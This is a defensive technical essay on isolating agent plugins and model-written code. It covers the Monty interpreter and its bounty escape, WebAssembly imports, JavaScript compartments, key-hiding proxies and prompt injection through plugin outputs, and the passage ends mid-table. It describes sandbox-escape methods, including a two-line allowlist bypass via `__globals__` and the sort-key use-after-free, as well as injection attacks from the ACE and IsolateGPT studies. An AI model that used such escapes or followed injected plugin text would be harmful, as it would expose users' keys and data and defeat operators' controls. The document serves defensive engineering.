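An access list shows who may use a file, but anyone who holds a capability can pass it on, so an operator has to work out where it went. Revoking a capability also takes planning. Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that the owner can hand out a wrapper around the resource and later disable the wrapper.

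An ordinary Python reference makes a poor capability because it gives access to too much. For example, a plugin that holds `fetch_rates` can use `fetch_rates.__globals__` to reach the global variables of the module where the function was defined. The design needs a language in which holding a function lets a plugin call it and do nothing else.

### Monty's missing operations

Monty is a new Python interpreter written in Rust. It compiles source code to its own bytecode and contains no part of CPython. Pydantic contrasts it with the usual approach to containers, which starts with a complete system and removes the dangerous parts until the result seems safe enough.

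A plugin in Monty can't open a network connection because the interpreter has no operation that opens one. Pydantic's *Security Model* explicitly distinguishes this from blocking such an operation. The same applies to starting programs, reading environment variables and calling native code. The exceptions are the clock and the operating system's source of random numbers, which plugins can use by default. A host can freeze the clock to prevent a plugin from measuring how long something takes, and can fix the random numbers.

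Several functions that other sandboxes have to withhold are therefore harmless. Monty includes `eval` and `exec`, and the code they run has the same limits as the code that called them. A plugin can import `os`, but `os.getenv` only produces a request, and the host controls the response. In one of Pydantic's examples, the host answers from a made-up environment with one variable, `STAGE`, set to "test".

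Plugins reach the outside world mainly through host functions. When a plugin uses a name it never defined, the interpreter pauses and reports the name to the host, as Pydantic's *Host Functions* explains. The host looks up the name in a table prepared in advance. If the entry is a function and the plugin calls it, the interpreter pauses again while the host runs the function and returns the result. If the name isn't in the table, the plugin gets an ordinary `NameError`. A host can also handle each pause itself, for example to log the call, ask the user for approval, or save the paused program and resume it the next day.

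The function itself stays on the host, and the plugin has only a stand-in for it. The path `fetch_rates.__globals__["os"]` therefore leads nowhere.

A host can also wrap selected objects for the plugin, or mount a folder. Mounting is an example of a real capability. Monty opens the folder once and performs every later file operation relative to that open descriptor. A file name containing `..`, or a link that someone swaps in during the lookup, can't lead outside the folder because every step of the lookup starts from that descriptor.

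### An import that Python never sees

For the currency converter, the host could supply a small module called `rates`. This version leaves out `decimal` and calculates with ordinary fractions:

```python
from pydantic_monty import ExternalModule, Monty

rates = ExternalModule({"fetch_rates": fetch_rates})

code = """
import json
from rates import fetch_rates
json.loads(fetch_rates("USD"))["EUR"] * 20
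"""

with Monty() as pool:
    with pool.checkout(external_modules={"rates": rates}) as session:
        print(session.feed_run(code))
```

The first import gets Monty's own `json` module, which has no connection to CPython's, so `json.codecs.sys` can't reach the host's `sys`. Monty has no `rates` module, so at the second import it pauses and passes the request to the host. The host's side of Monty looks only in the `external_modules` table. It never calls `__import__`, searches `sys.meta_path` or reads `sys.modules`, so the modules the agent has loaded don't affect the result. It finds `rates` in the table and returns a module with one attribute, a stand-in for `fetch_rates`.

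If the plugin imports a name that is missing from the table, such as `subprocess`, Monty looks for `subprocess.py` in the plugin's working directory. It can find one only if the host has mounted a folder or answers file requests. If the file exists, Monty runs it as plugin code with the same powers as the rest of the plugin. Otherwise, the import fails with `ModuleNotFoundError`.

The host can't put a real Python module in the table. Pydantic rejects module objects because they would expose whatever they had imported, which is how `numpy` exposed `os` in Agenta. The host has to list each attribute instead, and Monty drops any whose name starts with an underscore. Monty requests a supplied module from the host each time it is imported, so a host can replace `rates` during a session and the next import will bind the new version.

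### What Pydantic doesn't promise

Pydantic guarantees that a plugin can reach only what the host gives it, but not that what the host gives it is safe. A host function that accepts any path gives the plugin access to the file system, and one that accepts any web address gives it access to the network. Pydantic advises keeping functions narrow, for example by providing `read_customer(id)` instead of `read_file(path)`.

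Monty has other, less obvious limitations. After a plugin hits its memory or time limit, Monty's memory may be corrupt, and the host has to discard the session itself. Nothing stops the host from continuing to use the session, and later code may appear to work. Monty also doesn't check who made a saved session. An attacker who can alter the saved file can change the session's resource limits and make it request host functions, so the host has to protect the file. Memory that a host function uses doesn't count towards the plugin's limit.

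For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had an AI coding agent examine Monty in May. Programs that used unsupported features or missing resources generally failed cleanly, with an error inside the sandbox. This is useful evidence about ordinary programs, but Pydantic had already run a harder test by paying people to attack Monty.

### The bounty

In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a server whose only sandbox was Monty. The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and people submitted 65 claims. Owen Kwan of Veria Labs was the first to report a working escape, less than 48 hours after the launch. Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for a weakness in the server's virtual file system that didn't expose the secret.

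*Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026), Pydantic's account of the escape, traced it to two bugs that were dangerous only in combination. Rust's compiler normally rejects programs that could misuse memory. But programmers can mark a section `unsafe` to do things the compiler can't check, and must then guarantee its correctness themselves. Monty used `unsafe` code to let Python objects refer to each other freely without slowing the interpreter.

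The other bug was in the garbage collector. Monty counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If two lists contain each other, their counts never reach zero, so Monty also needs a collector. The collector starts from a set of objects known to be in use, called roots, follows their references, and frees whatever it didn't reach. Monty's developers had left some objects out of the roots, including a list that `list.sort` was still sorting.

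Python lets a program pass `sort` a function that computes the value to sort by. Kwan wrote one that made the garbage collector run during the sort. The collector freed the list, and Kwan arranged for his own data to take its place. The interpreter then treated that data as a list, which let him run his own code and read the secret from an environment variable. This kind of bug, called a use after free, has caused escapes from many programs written in C.

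Pydantic says that without the `unsafe` code, the collector's mistake would probably have crashed Monty or produced wrong results, but almost certainly wouldn't have let anyone run code. The developers had tested the `unsafe` code with a tool made for that purpose and had written down the conditions it relied on, but they hadn't considered that a faulty collector could break those conditions.

Version 0.0.16 fixed the known cases by adding to the roots every object that the `unsafe` code depended on, and the developers audited the remaining `unsafe` code again. Hewitt acknowledged that the collector's design still didn't rule out missing roots, so a later change to Monty could leave out another one. He also said that over a million attacks finding a single issue was a testament to the design. The number of requests is weak support for that, because many may have been harmless or near copies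 of each other, and one working escape was enough to defeat the sandbox.

The second round opened at the end of May with a prize of $10,000, which Hugging Face and the software company Prefect helped to fund. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped the sandbox or read a secret, and that Pydantic paid no bounty. People reported crashes, gaps in the resource limits and differences from CPython. The announcement gives no participation figures, so it is hard to tell how much effort went into attacking the sandbox.

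A third and final round ran in August, with a prize of up to $20,000. Pydantic extended it to escapes from a mounted folder and crashes of the server that manages the plugins. The rules, Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, again specified that there was no second sandbox behind the interpreter. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, a later product page, mentions the round but not its result. By 24 November, Pydantic (2026) had released version 1.7.0 and labelled it stable and ready for production.

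### How a WebAssembly module asks for powers

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. Its instructions do arithmetic, control the order of execution, and read and write the module's own memory. None of them opens a file or makes a system call. For anything else, a module must declare an import, giving a module name, an item name and a type. Here is a complete currency converter in WebAssembly's text notation:

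```
(module
  (import "rates" "get" (func $get (param i32 i32) (result f64)))
  (func (export "convert") (param f64 i32 i32) (result f64)
    (f64.mul (local.get 0)
             (call $get (local.get 1) (local.get 2)))))
```

The second line declares an imported function that takes two whole numbers representing currencies and returns a fraction. The rest defines `convert`, which calls that function and multiplies the result by the amount.

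Before a module can run, the host must supply something of the right type for every import. If one is missing or has the wrong type, none of the module's code runs. In Python, by contrast, a forbidden import fails only when the program reaches that line. The host can also read the list of imports in advance to see everything the module could request.

Refusing to start is sometimes too strict. A program may declare a network function it needs only for one rarely used feature. The host can supply a substitute that always reports an error, so the rest of the program still works.

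A module's list of imports doesn't show how much power each one carries. A module with a single import called `run_command` would have nearly all the host's authority. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* describes a critical flaw of this kind in a tool that ran model-written Python in Pyodide, the WebAssembly build of CPython. The tool left Pyodide's bridge to JavaScript open, so any Python program could import the `js` module and act on the JavaScript environment outside. The attack didn't depend on a flaw in WebAssembly itself. n8n's Pyodide sandbox had also let users escape.

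*Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a smaller arrangement. Willison maintains several open-source tools whose plugins run with the full privileges of the application. In June 2026, he released an early package that runs MicroPython, a compact version of Python, inside WebAssembly. Even if a plugin exploits a bug in MicroPython, it remains inside the WebAssembly module and has only that module's imports.

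### Compartments and LavaMoat

The JavaScript language has no operations for files or networks either. Browsers and Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, provide them through global objects such as `fetch` and modules such as `fs`. A JavaScript function doesn't expose the variables of the file that defined it, so it makes a better capability than a Python function.

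A Compartment, a feature proposed for the JavaScript standard, gives code its own global object and its own way of resolving imports. Developers can already use Compartments through a library called SES. The host first calls `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects that all code shares. Otherwise, a plugin could change how arrays work and affect the agent. `lockdown` also blocks an escape route much like those in Python. A plugin could use any JavaScript function to reach a constructor that turns text into code with access to the ordinary globals, so SES replaces that constructor with one that throws an error. The host then creates a Compartment and puts in it only the objects the plugin should have.

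LavaMoat, a set of tools developed for the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, applies this to a whole application. A JavaScript program often contains hundreds of packages by different authors, and normally each has the full authority of the process. LavaMoat runs each package in its own Compartment according to a policy file. An entry for the converter might look like this:

```json
{
  "resources": {
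    "currency-converter": {
      "globals": { "fetch": true },
      "packages": { "decimal.js": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The package can use `fetch` and import `decimal.js`. It can't access other powerful globals, and importing `fs` fails. A policy can also permit one function from a Node.js module without permitting the rest.

Writing hundreds of entries by hand would be impractical, so LavaMoat scans the packages and drafts the policy, which developers then review. If an update to a text-formatting package needs the network, the new draft contains a line granting network access, which a reviewer can question. But if the package was already malicious when LavaMoat drafted the first policy, the draft permits whatever the malicious code uses.

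A grant can also spread from one package to another. If the converter has no access to `fetch` but may import a package for web requests, it can send its requests through that package. A reviewer therefore has to consider what each permitted package lets its callers do. Also, `"fetch": true` permits requests to every address on the internet, though the converter needs only one. A developer who wants to grant less has to write a narrower function, much as in Monty.

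Compartments don't limit processor time or memory. A plugin with an endless loop freezes everything else on the same thread, including the agent.

### Which libraries still run

| Design | What runs | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Monty | A subset of Python, with its own versions of modules such as `json`, `re`, `datetime` and `asyncio` | Packages that need installing, and anything that relies on native code |
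| WebAssembly | Programs and libraries that somebody has compiled for it, including `numpy` in Pyodide | Ordinary compiled extensions, and programs whose imports the host can't supply |
| Compartments and LavaMoat | Most packages written entirely in JavaScript | Packages that alter the built-in objects; native add-ons may load if permitted, but then run outside the restrictions |

Monty is the most limited of these options, and Pydantic wrote that it would probably never support third-party packages. The host can instead run a library itself and let the plugin call its functions. In Pydantic's demonstration, an agent extracts prices from web pages with Beautiful Soup, a library for searching HTML. The library runs on the host, and the model's code receives simple objects with the text and methods it needs. Each library needs extra code, all of which runs with the host's authority. The demonstration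 also gives the plugin an `open_page` function that takes a web address, so a host that copied the idea would have to restrict which addresses the function accepts.

For short programs that mostly call tools, the missing packages seem to matter little. In October 2026, Pydantic compared eight models on long tasks, first calling tools one at a time and then writing programs that ran in Monty. Seven models completed more tasks with Monty, and the eighth completed all of them both ways. Pydantic had built the test around tools, so the results provide little evidence about work such as data analysis. Pydantic's *Logfire sandboxes* describes a separate service, planned for code that needs `numpy`, that would run full CPython on other providers' machines.

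### Does this only move the trust?

The main objection to these designs is that the host must still trust the interpreter and every function it exposes, even though it no longer trusts a list of modules. The first Monty bounty exposed mistakes in both. Besides the memory bug, there was a false alarm when one participant wrote to a simulated secret file and others read it and thought they had won. Pydantic traced this to the host's side of the file system. The developer who designed that interface admitted it was so bad that he had misused it himself.

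Prefect, which used Monty inside its own product, helped fund the second round. In Pydantic's announcement, Prefect said it did so because "a sandbox escape is a host compromise" when the interpreter runs inside the application. Pydantic has since moved Monty into a separate process.

Defenders of the approach can reply that there is less to trust. An escape from Monty requires a bug, which Pydantic takes responsibility for fixing and pays people to report, whereas an escape from restricted CPython can use ordinary features that Python's developers don't treat as vulnerabilities.

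Host functions also put decisions in one place. On the podcast Talk Python, Monty's design was described as a natural place to inspect web addresses and restrict file paths. Many agents lack such a place. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that all of them enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed untrusted input.

The claim that a small interpreter is easier to trust has less support than it seems. Monty had an exploitable bug in April, when it was small, and it has since grown to support more of Python's syntax and standard library. Even Wasmtime, an established WebAssembly runtime also written in Rust, still had serious flaws after its developers had checked its `unsafe` code, tested it with random inputs and put thousands of hours into its compilers. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports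 that they then searched it for three weeks with language models and found 11 security flaws, including two critical ones that could let a module escape the sandbox. The project had published a third as many advisories in all of 2025.

Neither critical flaw affected the compiler and processor type that most production systems used. One also affected only hosts that had turned off Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, a type of attack on processors. Those protections are on by default, according to Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language's security database. The search found no new flaws after its second week, which is some evidence that those tools can find only a limited number.

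But AI tools for finding bugs keep improving. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover 21 known bugs from source code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate work, the researchers found previously unknown bugs in the Rust compiler, on which both Monty and Wasmtime depend, and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before running them inside the kernel. A sandbox that survived a bounty in the summer of 2026 faces stronger attackers by the end of the year, so its developers need to use these tools before attackers do.

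### Has anyone proved such an interpreter safe?

A mathematical proof would answer the question for whatever it covers. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language article *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs show that 239 entry points into those libraries won't crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover compiled RISC-V code in single-threaded programs running in a simulated Linux environment. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including one in the widely used XML parser libexpat.

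This is close to what a sandbox needs, since a bug that misuses memory can cause a crash or, as in Kwan's attack on Monty, an escape. But an interpreter must also prevent any program an attacker writes from acting on the host except through the functions the program was given. Proofs that libraries don't crash don't establish this broader property. Pydantic still relies on tests, audits and bounties to make its case for Monty.

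Wasmtime has come closer. Researchers had formally verified the rules that Cranelift, its main compiler, uses to turn WebAssembly operations into processor instructions, but one of the two critical flaws was in those rules. A change in version 32 had introduced it, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. Once the developers updated the model, the verification found the same bug that the language models had found. The Bytecode Alliance plans to run the verification on every change to the rules. That still won't cover Wasmtime's other compiler, which contained the second critical flaw.

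As Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, somebody also has to write down what a program should do before anyone can prove that the program does it, and this is harder for software than for mathematics. Much of the requirement for a capability interpreter is fairly easy to state, because the interpreter should affect nothing outside itself except by calling host functions. There is no such general rule for what the host functions should do. Even if a proof showed that `read_file(path)` returns exactly the file the plugin requested, the plugin could still request the agent's keys.

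## Hiding the agent's internals from a plugin

To keep the agent's keys and other secrets from a plugin, the host's developers have to decide what the plugin may reach. The currency converter needs one function and returns one number. Everything else the host holds is an agent internal, and most agents have several kinds:

| Agent internal | Harm if a plugin reads it | Harm if a plugin changes it |
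|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as keys and passwords | An attacker can act as the user from any computer until somebody cancels them | The agent may work in an account that the attacker controls |
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | An attacker can word a prompt injection to fit the agent's rules and tools | The model gets new instructions in the operator's name |
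| Conversation memory | The plugin learns whatever the user has said, including health or financial details | The model may treat a false statement as the user's own |
| Other plugins' data | The plugin gets documents or contacts that the user shared with another service | The plugin can falsify a competitor's results |
| Database sessions, the open connections through which the host runs queries | The plugin can read every record that the host can read | The plugin can alter or delete records without going through the host's permission checks |
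| The sandbox's policy objects, such as its import allowlist | The plugin learns what the sandbox permits | The plugin can permit itself everything |

The converter's own import check has the weakness in the last row. `checked_import` is a Python function in the plugin's built-ins, and its `__globals__` attribute leads to the host's set of permitted modules. Without a guard on attributes, two lines defeat the allowlist:

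```python
__builtins__["__import__"].__globals__["ALLOWED"].add("os")
import os
```

### Unreachable objects and secret designs

Hiding an object means leaving the plugin no path to it. The sandbox's design doesn't have to be secret. A plugin's author can safely know that `ALLOWED` contains `json` and `decimal`, as long as the plugin can't change the set. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers being ignorant of the design.

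The system prompt is hard to keep secret because the model reads it and may repeat it in an answer. Operators should assume that attackers will see it, and should never put a key in it.

agex, a framework for agents that write and run Python, uses both kinds of hiding. According to agex's documentation, its versions of `dir()` and `help()`, which normally list an object's attributes, list only the ones that the developer has approved. This alone would be secrecy, since code can try a name that it hasn't seen in a list. The protection comes from a separate check that refuses access to any attribute the developer hasn't approved.

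### Why an underscore hides nothing

Python programmers mark an attribute as private by starting its name with an underscore. The Python documentation's *Classes* explains that this is only a convention, which the language cannot enforce. If the class `RateClient` stores its key as `_key`, any code that holds an instance `client` can read `client._key`.

A plugin can still read an attribute whose name starts with two underscores. Inside the `RateClient` class, Python changes `__key` to `_RateClient__key`, so `client.__key` fails outside the class, but `client._RateClient__key` works. Python does this mainly to prevent accidental name clashes, such as when a class that extends `RateClient` reuses the name.

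A leading underscore protects an attribute only if the sandbox blocks access to names that start with one, as RestrictedPython's compiler does. The host's developers then have to name every secret this way, because a plugin can still read a key stored as `api_key`.

### A context object for the converter

The simplest way to hide an internal is not to pass it to the plugin. A host can give each plugin a context object, which holds only what that plugin needs:

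```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from typing import Callable

@dataclass
class ConverterContext:
    fetch_rates: Callable      # takes a currency code, returns the service's reply
    decimal_places: int

context = ConverterContext(fetch_rates=fetch_rates, decimal_places=2)
```

The converter calls `context.fetch_rates("USD")` and rounds the result to two decimal places. If the exchange-rate service requires a key, `fetch_rates` adds it on the host's side.

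Suppose a German user later asks for a decimal comma. The agent object already holds the user's preferences, so a developer adds a field called `agent` to the context. The plugin can now read the preferences, and much else:

```
context.agent
  -> preferences         the number format that the developer wanted to share
  -> memory              the conversation
  -> keys["mail"]        the password for the user's mail
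  -> plugins["drive"]    another plugin and the files it has open
```

None of these names starts with an underscore and none of the values is a module, so the attribute guard that adds a module check to RestrictedPython's default would allow them all. The developer should have added a text field called `decimal_mark` and set it to a comma.

A function can also expose an object. If the host sets `context.fetch_rates` to the method `client.fetch_rates`, Python keeps a reference to `client` in the method's `__self__` attribute. When `client` holds the service's key, an unguarded plugin can read the key through `context.fetch_rates.__self__`. A context object reduces the number of paths that guards have to cover, but in ordinary Python it doesn't replace the guards.

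### Wrappers and copies

When a plugin needs only part of a larger object, the host can give it a wrapper that exposes only certain attributes and methods. A wrapper written in ordinary Python usually stores the real object in one of its attributes, where a plugin can reach it unless attribute access is guarded. In Monty, the plugin gets only a stand-in for the object, as it does for host functions.

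With Monty's wrapper, `ClassInstance`, the developer lists the attributes and methods that the plugin may use, and both lists start empty. In an example from Pydantic's *Host Objects*, a configuration object has a setting called `retries` and a secret called `api_key`, and the host permits only `retries`. When the plugin tries to read `cfg.api_key`, it gets the error that Python gives for an attribute that doesn't exist. The plugin can assign new values to attributes, but this changes only its own copy.

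Developers can write `'all'` instead of listing attributes. This leaves out names that start with an underscore, but it would expose `api_key`.

A permitted method may return another object with secrets of its own. Monty doesn't wrap that object automatically, and the call fails unless the developer has written a function that chooses what to expose. Like host functions, permitted methods have to check their arguments. In Pydantic's example, a plugin can call a bank account's `withdraw` method but not its `close` method. The sample `withdraw` doesn't check the amount, so a plugin could overdraw the account.

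With its Versioned state setting, agex serializes all data at the boundary of each task, converting it to a form that can be stored and rebuilt. The model's code works on copies and never holds a reference to the host's objects, so it can't change those objects.

A copy of the whole `agent` object would include its keys, so the host has to choose which fields to copy. Copies also go out of date, and a host can't usefully copy an open connection. The host also has to handle returned results carefully, since smolagents' remote executor had a serious flaw because it rebuilt objects from untrusted data.

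agex's documentation calls its security model a "walled garden" and doesn't offer it as a substitute for a virtual machine when the code comes from unknown sources. Even with copies, a plugin that escapes inside the host's process can find the originals in memory.

### Keeping keys out of the process

Pydantic therefore runs Monty's plugins in worker processes that start with no environment variables, except for one system variable on Windows. New processes inherit environment variables by default, so a developer who builds such a worker has to request an empty set explicitly. A worker started this way would not have contained the secret that Owen Kwan read in the first Monty bounty.

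A worker can still receive secrets later. By default, Monty uses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions before replacing it, and a plugin that takes over a worker could see the data of every later session on it. Pydantic advises using a new worker for each session when the people running code don't trust each other. The host also treats everything a worker sends back as untrusted.

Files can also contain keys. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers using the company's agent software, lists more than a dozen files and file types that commonly contain credentials, including `.env`, `~/.aws/credentials` and `.npmrc`. It warns that even read-only access to a folder of source code can expose them. Emptying the environment doesn't help if an escaped plugin can open these files under the user's account.

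The strongest arrangement keeps the key away from the whole agent. Anthropic recommends running a proxy, a program that forwards network requests, outside the agent's sandbox. The converter would request the dollar rate without a key. The proxy would check that the request was for the exchange-rate service, add the key and forward the request. An attacker who took over both the plugin and the agent still wouldn't find the key in their memory. The operator can also store all keys and log every request in one place.

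HTTPS makes this harder because it encrypts a request all the way from the program to the service. An ordinary proxy can't see inside the request or add a key to it. Anthropic describes two solutions:

- **A custom tool:** The agent calls a function, and a service outside the sandbox makes the real request. For example, a tool for the version-control system Git can pass the agent's commands to a Git proxy, which adds the credentials before it contacts the remote repository.
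- **A proxy that decrypts traffic:** The proxy decrypts each request, adds the key and encrypts the request again. The agent's environment has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, including Node.js's `fetch` by default, so the operator has to redirect their traffic by other means.

Either way, the plugin can use the key without being able to copy it. If the key for exchange rates also permits purchases, the plugin can try to buy something through the proxy. The operator should use a key with fewer permissions or have the proxy check what each request would do.

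### The confused deputy

A proxy that makes the purchase is a confused deputy, like the `save_report` function that overwrites the agent's settings. A plugin can also be a confused deputy when a user with few permissions gets it to do something only an administrator may do.

FreeSDN guards against this by checking two sets of permissions. When a plugin calls one of the platform's functions, FreeSDN first checks whether the plugin declared the necessary permission in its settings file. If a logged-in user's request led to the call, FreeSDN also checks that user's permissions. Suppose a plugin has declared that it changes devices, and a user who is only allowed to view devices asks it to register a new one. The first check passes, but the second fails, so FreeSDN refuses the call.

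The second check doesn't apply when no user is attached to the call. FreeSDN lists four such cases:

- An outside service calls the plugin's public web address.
- An automation rule runs.
- The plugin does scheduled or background work.
- FreeSDN's AI assistant calls one of the plugin's tools.

The plugin then acts with the permissions it declared. FreeSDN chose this deliberately because automated work belongs to an organisation, not to one person.

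The assistant's calls are the most exposed to prompt injection, and FreeSDN has a separate check for them. Each tool must specify the permission a user needs to call it. If the plugin's author leaves this out, only the highest class of administrator can use the tool. But this check only controls who may start the tool, which then receives the user's account object and a database object directly, without the functions that normally limit a plugin to one organisation's data.

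FreeSDN also passes a raw database session to plugin code that runs when an administrator installs, starts, upgrades or removes a plugin. The plugin can use the session to run any SQL command. FreeSDN's own functions, not the database, keep organisations' data separate, so such a command can read another organisation's records. Passing the session has the same effect as carelessly including the `agent` field in the converter's context.

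Even if FreeSDN closed these gaps, checking the user's permissions would not stop every prompt injection. If an administrator's assistant read a web page with a hidden instruction to add a device and followed it, the check would pass because the administrator is allowed to add devices.

### How a plugin's output can steer the model

A plugin that can't reach any of the agent's internals still returns a result. The agent usually adds that result to the model's context, the text the model uses to choose its next action. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, explain that every part of the context can influence that choice. Language models don't separate data from instructions the way a processor can when it marks an area of memory as data and refuses to run it as code.

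An early example is ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 and later turned into a similar feature called Actions. Each plugin was a web service on its developer's server, with a written description that OpenAI added to the model's context. The developer's code didn't run inside ChatGPT, so it couldn't access ChatGPT's objects.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined 268 of these plugins and tested the ones that looked risky. One, AMZPRO, helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its description instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English. When the researchers enabled AMZPRO and wrote in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English, even though it had not used the plugin. All enabled plugins shared one conversation, so text from any of them could affect the rest.

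Other plugins received private data because ChatGPT or the user sent it to them. PDF Exporter received the conversations it saved, including a user's credentials in one test. ChatSSHPlug asked users for the password or private key to their servers. Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data and six that could take over a ChatGPT session. Bugs or poor practice could have the same effect as malice, so they didn't claim that the developers were malicious. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed and recommended a separate sandbox for each plugin, with a defined way to share information between them.

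### IsolateGPT

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) runs each plugin in a "spoke", a separate process with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A central hub receives the user's requests and connects the spokes.

Suppose a user wants to email a file from a cloud drive. The hub chooses the email plugin and passes the request to its spoke. That spoke's model determines that it needs the file and sends the hub a request for a plugin that can fetch it. The hub compares this request with its plan for the task and prompts the user for permission, with a warning if the request is unexpected. It then forwards the request to the cloud drive's spoke. The parts of the system that relay messages are ordinary code without a language model, so an injected instruction can't redirect them.

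Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a similar system without isolation. In the system without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user approved it. A permission request appeared in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning. The researchers didn't measure how many people would approve the request anyway.

They also timed 103 ordinary requests, with every permission granted automatically:

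| Type of request | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time in IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One plugin | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several plugins | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |
| Plugins that work together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was below 30% for 75.73% of the requests, but 42 of the requests used no plugin. For tasks with several plugins, isolation roughly doubled the waiting time, mostly because each spoke's model had to make its own plan. With 10 to 13 plugins, the average wait rose from 58 seconds to 127. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run, based on a tenth of the requests. Each spoke started from scratch in the test, so a system that kept spokes running would be faster. Both systems gave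 correct answers equally often when they used plugins.

### Attacks that isolation doesn't stop

IsolateGPT tries to stop an attack from spreading beyond a single plugin, not to prevent one within it. In one test, Wu and colleagues used two ride-hailing plugins, one of which tried to add $10 to the other's fares. The attack failed because the malicious plugin's instructions stayed in its own spoke.

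In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) made a similar attack work by putting the instructions in the malicious plugin's output. The plugin's spoke repeated them to the hub, where another model read them and reported an inflated fare for the honest plugin. In a second attack, the output included a claim that fare plugins were compromised, and the hub stopped before it consulted the honest one. A third attack used the malicious plugin's description to instruct the hub's planner to leave out the competing plugin. The attacks needed only text that the hub's models would read, so each plugin stayed in its own process.

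Li and colleagues' own system, also called ACE, makes its plan before it reads any text from a plugin. A model receives only the user's request and writes a short program with placeholders such as "load a document" and "summarise text". ACE then matches each placeholder with an installed plugin, checking each plugin separately so that one plugin's description can't rule out another. A plugin's output can supply a value to the program but can't add a step. ACE blocked all three attacks and every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of prompt injection tests. A fixed plan is less suitable for a request such as "find the installation guide and follow it", where the user wants outside text to determine the steps.

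Kim and colleagues let the agent plan as it goes but hide untrusted results from its main model. The main model receives a label such as `#DATA0` in place of the text and can pass the label to another tool. If it needs a fact from the text, a second model with few or no privileges reads it and returns the answer under another label. The system prompts the user for approval before untrusted data goes into a sensitive operation, such as sending an email, or before the main model treats the data as instructions.

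No attack succeeded against this system in two sets of tests. It completed 55.67% of tasks securely in the first set, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, and 67.79% in the second, compared with 2.63%. As in IsolateGPT, users in Kim and colleagues' design still have to judge the requests that the system refers to them.

The currency converter's result should be a number, so the host can use a simpler rule and reject anything that isn't a `Decimal` within a plausible range before the model sees it. The host should check for that exact type, because a plugin could define a subclass of `Decimal` that turns into a sentence when the host displays it. It should also replace the plugin's error messages with a fixed one, since they can contain instructions too. The number may still be wrong, in which case an agent that uses it to pay an invoice will pay the wrong amount.

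## Granting network access

The currency converter needs current exchange rates, so its host has to give it some network access. An import allowlist is too coarse to control that access, because approving a web library also approves every address the library can reach.

### What approving a web library allows

A developer might authorise `requests`, a Python library for communicating with web services, in smolagents so that model-written code can look up exchange rates. LocalPythonExecutor checks the import, but according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654*, it doesn't check the addresses that the code passes to `requests.get` and `requests.post`. The code can therefore call an attacker's server or a machine on the developer's internal network, as well as the exchange-rate service.

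In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send requests to an address the attacker chooses. Because the requests come from the server, they can reach machines that the attacker can't reach directly. For example, an office database may refuse connections from the internet but accept them from the machine that runs the agent. *SSRF Protection*, part of the manual for the PHP web framework Nette, lists routers' administration pages and databases without passwords among the typical targets.

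It also lists the metadata service, which cloud providers offer to their virtual machines at 169.254.169.254. A program on the machine can request temporary credentials from this service, which returns them because the request comes from that machine. Miggo warns that an attacker could use these credentials to take control of the developer's cloud environment.

The official record, MITRE's *huggingface smolagents LocalPythonExecutor requests.post server-side request forgery* (2026), dates from 18 February and lists version 1.24.0. A demonstration of the attack was already public, and Hugging Face had not responded to the person who reported the flaw. MITRE's record gives the flaw a severity score of 6.3, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) gives it 9.8 under the same version of the scoring system. The lower score assumes that the attacker needs an account and does limited damage, and the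 higher one assumes neither. The more accurate score depends on what the agent's machine can reach. An attacker can do far more damage through a cloud server with administrator credentials in its metadata service than through a laptop on a home network.

Miggo calls this a design weakness, not a mistake in one line of code, and lists no patched version. A developer who wanted exchange rates probably didn't mean to expose the office database, although Hugging Face could reasonably reply that the developer authorised a library whose purpose is to send requests. The import list gave the developer no way to allow access to the exchange rates without also allowing access to the database.

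The address check has to cover every connection, whichever library opens it. If the check were only in `requests`, a plugin could bypass it through another library. For example, the `read_csv` function in `pandas` accepts a web address in place of a file name.

Hugging Face recommends running untrusted code in a remote executor. If the executor is outside the developer's network, the code can no longer reach the office database, but it can still send any data it was given to any address on the internet.

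### Four ways to grant access

A host can choose among four grants:

| Grant | What the plugin can do | What can leak | Reach into internal systems | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Work on data that the host supplies | Nothing over the network, if name lookups are blocked too | None | Almost none |
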